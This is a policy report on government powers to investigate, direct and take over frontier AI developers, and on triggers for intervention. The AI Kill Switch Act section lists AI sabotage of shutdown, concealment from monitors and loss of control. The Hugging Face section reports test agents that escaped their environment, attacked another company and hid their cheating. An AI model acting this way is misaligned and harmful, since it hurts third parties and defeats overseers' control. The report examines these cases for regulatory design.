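# State powers to investigate, direct and take over AI developers, and their effect on what developers report

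## What step-in powers are, and who holds them over AI developers in late 2026

A step-in power is a public authority's legal power to investigate, direct or take control of an organisation it does not own. Governments have long held such powers over banks, nuclear plants, utilities, schools and local councils, where a failure inside one organisation can seriously harm people outside it. In 2026 the question of step-in powers arose for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

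The powers differ in how much control they leave to the people who run the organisation. In an investigation, the authority compels access to documents, systems, premises or staff, but the management still makes all other decisions. A direction is a binding order to do something or stop doing it, and the management keeps control of everything the order doesn't cover. In a takeover, the state or someone it appoints exercises the management's authority in its place, whether or not ownership changes. For example, an administrator who runs a failing water company for six months has taken it over even if the shareholders keep their shares.

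A fine differs from a step-in power because it penalises a breach, usually long after the event, and leaves the company to choose what to do next. Licensing applies earlier, since the company may not start until the authority agrees, though a regulator that can suspend a licence holds something close to a power to order a company to stop. A state that buys shares gains influence through votes and board seats under ordinary company law, limited by the size of its stake. A drafter needs to distinguish these tools because a bill can provide for very large fines and still give nobody the authority to make a developer switch off a model immediately.

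### The Australian Act

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 contains all three step-in powers. The Australian Parliament's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) added the Part, which at first covered only cyber security incidents. Since December 2024, the Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) has extended most of the Part to any serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, whatever the cause.

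No power in the Part can be used until the Minister for Home Affairs authorises it. Section 35AB sets the initial conditions. An incident must have occurred, be under way or be imminent, and it must affect, or be likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to the country's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. The Minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), official guidance from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, reproduces an older version of the section that covered only cyber incidents.

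Once those conditions hold, the mildest option is an information-gathering direction, which requires a company to give information to the Secretary, who heads the Home Affairs department. Its main use is to find out whether the government needs to go further.

An action direction requires the company to do, or not to do, a specified act. Before giving one, the Minister must find that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The Minister must also consult the company, unless the delay would defeat the direction's purpose. Under the 2024 amendments, an action direction can require one company to disclose personal information to another, but only if the minister responsible for privacy law agrees.

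The last option is an intervention request, under which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, acts on the company's systems itself, for example by altering data, installing a program or disconnecting a computer. This power still covers only cyber incidents, and the Minister may use it only where an action direction would not be a practical and effective response. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers.

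It seems fairest to describe an intervention request under Part 3A as a takeover of the affected system rather than of the whole company. The agency's decisions about that system replace the management's, which is the defining feature of a takeover. But Part 3A does not let anyone replace the directors, and the board continues to run the rest of the business.

The checks on these powers are mostly political. The Secretary must report to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security after using any of them and, unlike with other powers in the Act, may not delegate them to other officials. The 2021 Act exempted Part 3A decisions from review under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the usual route for contesting federal decisions. The High Court can still review them, because Parliament cannot remove its constitutional jurisdiction over federal officers.

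A separate power covers risks that have not yet turned into incidents. Section 32 of the legislation in force (Australian Parliament, 2026) allows the Minister to order the operator of a critical infrastructure asset to do or not do a specified thing where there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". The Minister must first take reasonable steps to negotiate in good faith, have an adverse security assessment of the company, and conclude that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The company then has at least 28 days to respond to the proposed order, or less if the matter is urgent. The Minister must consider the cost to the company and the effect on competition and customers, but must give the security assessment the greatest weight.

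The penalty for defying a section 32 direction is only 250 penalty units (the fixed sums Australian statutes use to set fines), compared with 2,000 for a telecommunications company that defies an order to stop supplying a service. Jill Slay's independent review of the Act found a "weak enforcement posture", according to an earlier Mondaq article, *Security Of Critical Infrastructure*. The Home Affairs department has proposed changes to these ministerial directions.

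### Whether the Act reaches an AI developer

The Act covers eleven sectors, and AI is not one of them. The nearest is data storage or processing. Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure* lists no asset class for AI. It lists data storage or processing assets as subject to the existing risk-management rules, but not to the stricter ones that took effect in June 2026. iTnews' *Gov puts forward second critical infrastructure security bill* reported that a 2021 draft of the definition covered any commercial data processing service that involves the use of one or more computers. A company that sells access to a model over the internet could fit that definition, although the explanatory memorandum was written with cloud and hosting businesses in mind.

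Under section 51, the Minister can also privately declare a particular asset to be critical infrastructure if it relates to one of the sectors, it is critical to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and public knowledge of its status would create a risk. The company normally gets 28 days to make submissions, and anyone who discloses the declaration commits an offence. A data centre in Australia that runs a frontier model is therefore within the Minister's reach. A San Francisco laboratory whose staff, servers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are in the United States is much harder to reach, whatever the definitions.

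Space technology is one of the eleven sectors, but Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *SOCI in space* (2026) points out that the government has never prescribed any space assets, so satellite operators as such have no duty under the Act to register assets or report cyber incidents. Directions under Part 3A, however, can concern any asset in a listed sector, prescribed or not, once an incident threatens critical infrastructure somewhere. The government could therefore give orders to a satellite operator that has no duty under the Act to report to it. An AI developer whose service fell within the data sector but outside the prescribed assets would be in the same position.

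The Australian government now plans a law aimed directly at frontier developers. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November ministers announced mandatory protections and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties as security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation of models, rapid notification of incidents and published safety frameworks, with "significant penalties" for not complying. There is no draft bill or starting date yet. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the review after the breach also proposed making it a crime for a company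 to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. These measures would add duties and penalties, but the announced list does not include a power to order a developer to stop.

### What existing US law offers

Most of the leading developers are American, so US federal law matters most. Congress has bills pending but has not enacted a step-in statute for AI, so the executive has to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks eleven groups of these powers by likely usefulness. It concludes that they could not support a full system of tracking and licensing, though several could support part of one.

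The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President steer industry for the sake of "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. Section 705 is an investigation power that allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 appears to have relied on it to make developers report on the training of large models, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. This was unusual because the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, while the order called for ongoing reports. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, but revoking it did not repeal the statute.

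Title I of the same Act is closer to a power to direct. It lets the President require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". In theory, the memorandum suggests, the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety conditions, or order a developer that fails them to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The memorandum describes this use as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic the government used the priority power to get masks and ventilators made, as Congress intended, but nobody has tested whether it can hold production back. The authorisation that the memorandum describes ran out in September 2025, so any use of these powers now depends on the terms of any renewal.

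Export controls have a firmer legal basis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of items, which can include software and data, that nobody may send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, so a control on a model could restrict what a laboratory shows its foreign staff. The Bureau can also write to a single company to require a licence for a given action, without changing the rules for everyone. Anthropic received an export-control order in June 2026, so the government has been prepared to use this power on a developer. Export controls govern who may receive an item, so they don't cover a developer that trains a dangerous model in the United States with American staff and shows it to nobody else. They also generally don't apply to software already published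 without restriction, which leaves openly released models largely outside them.

The third source is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the President may block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This could quickly cut a developer off from a foreign customer or investor. The Act is poorly suited to cases where the danger comes from the developer's own model and everyone involved is American.

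These statutes give the government one fairly good investigation power, if that power is still in force, and several powers to issue directions that work by restricting trade. None of them lets the government replace a developer's management.

### The order, the Accord and the Force

The Trump administration's own measures in 2026 have so far relied on developers' consent. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, directed officials to design a voluntary review of new models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of cyber capability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Under section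 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

That clause limits only what officials can build on section 3. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies hold under other laws, including those just described. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) accepts that the order puts no formal obligations on developers, but asks whether the government might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates". A developer that depends on federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to refuse. Courts can't easily review such pressure, because there is no formal order to challenge.

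The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The President and leading executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it asks the companies to assess their models' risks, test in-house how the models behave and let outsiders review them, but it seems to have no legal force. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure.

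On 4 October the President announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the President gave the Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" but no power to compel developers to do anything. El Cronista found no sign that the Force has a role in enforcing the Accord.

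The Force may matter more for its recommendations. Clayton has said that it will report within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force's charter calls for a review of how the government hears about breaches and hacks, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of such events, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article reports Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the initiative lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. That seems right under current law, since a later president could dissolve the Force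 as easily as this one created it.

### Who can do what now

In Britain, the relevant powers are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still going through Parliament in September 2026. The Bill would extend existing security rules to data centres, firms that manage other organisations' IT, and designated critical suppliers, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The consultant Ed Felix writes in *Building a resilient nation* that the Secretary of State could issue binding directions for national security, and that fines could reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported that in August the government floated further measures on directions to providers of essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. The Bill could cover an AI developer as a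 data centre operator or a critical supplier, but not merely for training a powerful model. A ban on risky vendors could still hurt a developer outside the Bill by stopping its customers from buying from it.

The European Union's AI Act has gone furthest in creating powers specifically over AI models, while California and New York have concentrated on reporting. The table lists each power on its own line. It omits Executive Order 14409 and the Accord because they grant no such powers.

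| Who | What they can do to an AI developer | Kind of power | Basis and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand documents and information, and evaluate a general-purpose model | Investigation | AI Act, in force |
| European Commission | Request safety measures, up to withdrawal of a model from the market, with fines for refusal | Direction | AI Act, in force |
| US President, through the Commerce Department | Compel information for national defence | Investigation | Defense Production Act, section 705; depends on renewal after September 2025 |
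| US President, through several agencies | Put some contracts ahead of others; allocate materials and facilities | Direction | Defense Production Act, Title I; same condition, and untested as a restraint on AI |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence before a controlled item goes abroad or to a foreign national | Direction | Export Administration Regulations, in force |
| US President | Block transactions and property with a foreign interest | Direction | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, after an emergency declaration |
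| California and New York | Require safety incident reports and seek penalties | Reporting duty with fines; no takeover | State laws; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| UK Secretary of State | Give national-security orders to bodies within the Bill's scope | Direction | Bill, before Parliament in September 2026 |
| Australian Home Affairs Secretary | Demand information about a serious incident | Investigation | Part 3A, in force; only for assets in a listed sector |
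| Australian Home Affairs Secretary | Order a specified act, or forbid one, during a serious incident | Direction | Part 3A, same limit |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Act on the company's systems during a cyber incident | Takeover of a system | Part 3A, same limit |
| Australian Home Affairs Minister | Order a specified act, or forbid one, to reduce a security risk | Direction | Section 32, in force; critical infrastructure assets only |
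| Proposed Australian regulator | Enforce duties on incident reports and independent evaluation | Mostly duties and fines | Announced November 2026; no draft bill |

These laws contain many powers to give directions, some powers to investigate, and no general power to take over a company that develops AI. Nearly all of them depend on someone in government knowing that something has gone wrong. The Australian Minister must be satisfied that there is an incident before authorising anything under Part 3A, and a subpoena is of little use to an official who does not know what to ask for. The developer usually knows first. If it expects a report to lead to an order, a prosecution or the loss of its own systems, it has a reason to report late or to report less.

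Some provisions of the Australian Act address this. For the most important systems, the Secretary can require the operator to install software that sends technical information straight to the Signals Directorate, so the government does not have to rely only on the company's own report. The operator cannot refuse on the ground that the information might incriminate it, but prosecutors cannot use that information against it in criminal proceedings. A telecommunications company that answers a notice for further information about a planned change gets no such protection, although individuals do. The plans for frontier developers do not settle whether they would be protected. The review after the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses, but the November announcement, as Piper Alderman observes, did not address limits on how the government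 may use what a developer reports.

A state's powers to investigate, direct and take over AI developers depend on information that developers may withhold because the state has those powers. Those who draft the powers cannot solve this problem by adding more of them.

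## Deciding what sets off an intervention

A trigger is the condition that must hold before an authority may use a step-in power. Drafters can choose from five main kinds: a measured number, a breach of a listed duty, a reported incident, the size of a system, and an official's judgement. Many laws combine them. Part 3A of the Australian Act, for example, requires both an incident and a minister's judgement that it is serious. The choice of trigger largely determines how early the authority can act and how much it relies on what the developer tells it.

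### A measured number: capital in American banks

The best-known numerical trigger is prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991 by adding section 38 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators had let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and many lost more money. Section 38 therefore sets out what regulators must do as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth minus what it owes, so it shows how much the bank can lose before its depositors, or the fund that insures them, lose money.

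Regulators use several ratios to sort banks into five categories, and the table shows two of these ratios. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets. The total risk-based ratio compares a broader measure of capital with assets weighted by risk, so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond. A bank that misses the threshold for any one ratio falls into a lower category.

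| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | Must file a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulator must do more, such as forcing a share sale or removing managers |
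| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Not used | Regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or justify another course |

Suppose an imaginary bank has $1,000 million of assets, $500 million of risk-weighted assets and $60 million of capital, all of it tangible common equity. Its leverage ratio is 6% and its risk-based ratio is 12%, so it is well capitalised. It then writes off $25 million of bad loans, leaving $35 million of capital and $975 million of assets. Its leverage ratio falls to 3.6%, and it must file a capital plan. Another $10 million of losses reduces the ratio to 2.6%, and the regulator must impose tougher measures. After a further $7 million of losses, the bank has $18 million of equity and $958 million of assets. Its equity is now 1.9% of its assets, below the 2% threshold, so the 90-day period begins.

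Congress put the line above zero so that a bank would still be solvent on paper when it fell below it. The regulator can choose something other than a receiver or conservator only if it documents why this would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees. It must then reconsider every 90 days. If the bank stays below the line for most of a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions, including a positive net worth.

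Silicon Valley Bank never entered this process. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity, so about $15 billion of losses on those bonds did not reduce Silicon Valley Bank's capital. Its leverage ratio at the end of 2022 was around 8%, well within the top category. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

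Subtracting the unrecorded $15 billion from equity would have put the bank's parent company far below the 2% line. The company had roughly $16 billion of equity and $209 billion of assets, so the subtraction leaves about $1 billion, or 0.5% of assets. The trigger failed because it did not measure the danger, and it would have failed even if every regulator had followed the rules. Supervisors had other powers and had found serious weaknesses at the bank, but the Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

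A numerical trigger can also come too late even when it measures the right thing, because banks recognise losses after the loans have gone bad. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that since 2008 every bank that had entered prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. A numerical trigger for AI would be even harder to get right, because AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, whereas banks share accounting standards and are regularly examined.

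### A breach of a listed duty: Anthropic's framework

An authority can instead act when a developer fails to do something the law requires. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, offers this as one possible way to block unsafe models. The framework would require large developers to publish safety documents, report serious incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. A government agency would then look for four violations:

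- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations. (A system card describes a model's abilities, tests and limits.)
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper job.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

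The agency could fine the developer or ban it from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe is imminent. It might also be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

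This approach has the advantage of being predictable, since a developer can usually tell whether it has published a document. Acting on the first three violations could also stop a deployment before anyone gets hurt. But those violations are mostly procedural, and a developer could publish everything on time while its model grew more dangerous. The fourth concerns danger itself, but it depends on a finding by the developer or by an evaluator that the developer may have chosen. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. These measures seem close to essential if the agency can't act on its own assessment.

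The list of four violations also omits failure to report a serious incident. Such a failure would expose a developer to civil penalties, but on its own it would not allow the agency to block a model. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, and a drafter should not assume that its list is complete.

### A reported incident: the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a trigger that depends on something going wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order them to use it.

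The bill has two tests for coverage. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. The company must also operate the system and offer it to third parties, and it and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

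A covered company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The term covers four things, provided that they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses):

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
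- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order a proportionate response. This could mean suspending certain accounts, ending all user access or shutting the system down. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

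Most violations, including a failure to report, could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. Defying a shutdown order for a week could therefore cost up to $140 million, which is a lot for a company with $500 million of revenue but bearable for one with tens of billions.

This trigger is late by design, since the Secretary can give an emergency order only after an incident. Its scope is also very uneven, because the second item requires deaths or enormous losses while the last two have no minimum harm. A coding agent that changed one of its own operating rules without permission could count as a loss of control, even if an engineer reversed the change a minute later. A regulator might receive many trivial reports and still miss a serious event that took place during a test.

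As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress does not enact it by then, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will do so as a member of the Democratic leadership in a House his party controls.

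### The size of a system: the Sanders and Casar bills

Size usually determines which companies a law covers, and some further event triggers the power to intervene. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make size alone enough, at least for a time. It would pause work on any AI system trained with at least 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

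During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

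By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25, and the pause applies. The two models would probably differ very little in what they can do.

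The current proposals draw the line in different places:

| Proposal | Test of computing power | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | At least 10^25 operations | None reported |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| ARI | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
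| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |

The third row comes from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI accepts that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better methods let developers match today's best models with less of it. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve, and it also catches a growing number of ordinary ones as large training runs become common. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The Sanders and Casar bills would have the new department's secretary adjust their threshold every year.

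A threshold in dollars has the further problem that it shifts with the price of computing. Suppose that an hour on one AI chip costs $2 and yields about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations. Then $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If prices halve, the same money buys twice as many, and models that were above the threshold could fall below it without changing. This could happen under the AI Kill Switch Act, which refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date.

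The bills also contain a permanent ban that depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might cover some models already on sale. Stan describes the bill's own test as narrower, requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. According to Roll Call, Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

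Neither bill is law. The Standard reports that Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. Both went to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. A Democratic House could give it a hearing in 2027, but President Trump opposes even much milder rules.

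### An official's judgement

The remaining option is to let an official decide whether the danger is serious enough. This is the only trigger that can cover a danger nobody thought to list, but it is also the easiest to abuse. An official could use it against a company that has annoyed the government, or spare one that has pleased it. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is not neutral, because it is campaigning for a statute, but its complaint about unspecified criteria is the main objection to unlimited discretion.

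ARI would keep the judgement but limit it. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue an emergency order, and they would need technical advice. The order could halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release. It would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

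Under many emergency powers, the company has to go to court while the order is already doing damage. The 72-hour limit in ARI's plan addresses this weakness by making the government go to court instead, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act puts that burden on the company. However, 72 hours is very little time to gather evidence about an unfamiliar model, especially if most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. An official might drop a justified order or go to court with a weak case.

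### The five triggers and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The table shows what each trigger would probably have done if the proposal had been law then.

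| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a hacking test | Possibly | After the test, if the score was usable |
| Anthropic's four violations | Not because of the breach alone | Later, if an assessment then found a significant risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Disputed | After the breach |
| Sanders and Casar pause | Almost certainly | Before the breach, during training |
| ARI's emergency power | Yes, if officials judged the harm severe | Once they knew which company to order |

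A numerical trigger would have depended on the test that went wrong. OpenAI was running that test to measure the models' hacking ability, so there may have been no final score before the attack. The agents were also looking for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A score obtained by cheating would have been a poor basis for a legal decision, although the cheating itself was strong evidence of danger.

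None of the four violations Anthropic lists describes a breach. The developer could have had its documents in order and a good evaluator, and the fourth violation would have applied only if someone had assessed the models and found a significant risk. Anthropic's separate duty to report incidents might have applied, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The deception would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

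The AI Kill Switch Act is the hardest case. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The outlet presents the breach as the event behind the bill, but the copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, before either company had announced the attack. The sponsors therefore seem to have had most of the text ready beforehand, which may explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

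The text is less clear about coverage than the press account suggests. It defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power, and puts the requirement to offer the system to others in the definition of a covered company. If OpenAI qualified because of its existing products, the unreleased model could still be one of its covered systems. But the company must have earned its $500 million from "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, OpenAI would not qualify through an unreleased model or one first sold in 2026. The law would then not cover the newest models during the period when their developers understand them least.

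The exception for testing is a bigger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so the exception stopped covering the attack once the agents got out. The agents' efforts to hide their cheating, which Axios describes, could then count as concealment, and the attack as a loss of control. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could argue that this covers the entire evaluation.

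The government has the better argument about the law's purpose, but OpenAI may have the better one about its wording. A drafter could settle the matter by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment. Even with that change, the reporting deadline would have been of little use. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. If it had learned of it only that day, its report would not have been due until 5 August, two weeks after the public knew.

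The Sanders and Casar pause would have applied much earlier. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train these models, but it was very probably above 10^25 operations. OpenAI could not lawfully have trained the unreleased model during the pause. GPT-5.6 Sol could have stayed in use if OpenAI had released it before the pause began, so the bill would not necessarily have prevented an attack by that model alone. The pause would also have stopped every other developer's large training runs, including those that never led to an attack.

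An official with ARI's emergency power could have used it on the unreleased model too. Hugging Face reported the attack about a week before OpenAI's announcement, but officials could not have ordered anyone to stop until they knew whose agents were responsible, and by then the attack was over. They would have had 72 hours to prepare a case that severe harm was still present or imminent, and OpenAI could have answered that it was already strengthening its protections.

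### What each trigger discourages

A numerical trigger gives a developer a reason not to measure. If a high score on a hacking test can stop a release, the developer may run the test less often, give the model weaker tools or choose an easier version of the test. Banks have similar incentives, but they must calculate their ratios every quarter by rules that someone else wrote. A drafter who wants to use a score therefore needs to specify which test is used, when it is run and who runs it.

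The incident trigger discourages reporting most directly, because the developer's own report can lead to a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day period begins when the company "becomes aware" of an incident, which makes it slightly safer for the company not to look for incidents. The Act's exception for testing gives the company a reason to describe any embarrassing event as part of a test. The daily fine for not reporting encourages disclosure, but only if the government has another way to find out about the incident. The bill makes voluntary disclosure of a violation a factor in setting fines, but it does not limit the use of an incident report as grounds for an order.

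A listed duty can encourage developers to report, because a missing report or evaluation is itself a violation. This is the main advantage of the first three violations Anthropic lists. The fourth weakens that incentive somewhat, because an honest finding of significant risk can lead to a ban, while a complacent finding does not. When intervention depends on an official's judgement, the effect is less clear, because a developer can't tell in advance which bad news will matter and may prefer to volunteer none.

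A trigger based on the size of a training run discourages developers the least from being open about safety. A developer may undercount the computing operations used in training, but it gains nothing by hiding a dangerous result, because the rule applies whatever the result was. The Sanders and Casar ban on precursor characteristics lacks this advantage, because a company could have to abandon a model if it looked for deception and found it.

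For these reasons, a drafter should probably use size to decide which developers the law covers, and let a failure to test or report trigger an intervention by itself. Emergency orders would still need an official's judgement, a short time limit and review by a court. The official should be able to act on evidence from anyone, including the victim of an attack, since the victim spoke first in the Hugging Face case.

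## Investigating a developer

An official who suspects that something has gone wrong at an AI developer usually needs evidence from inside the company before ordering it to do anything. The powers to get that evidence range from sending written questions to searching the premises. The stronger powers are useful even when nobody uses them, because a company is more likely to answer questions fully if the authority can come and check.

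### From a written request to a search

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains most of this range of powers. Section 165 lets the financial regulators require a firm to hand over specified information or documents. Such a request takes little effort to make, but the firm writes the answer itself.

Once a regulator appoints investigators, they can require people to attend an interview and answer questions. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a warning an engineer gave a manager in person. But they depend on memory, and employees may worry about their jobs. The Act generally stops prosecutors from using compelled answers against the person who gave them, except in prosecutions for lying to the investigators and a few similar offences.

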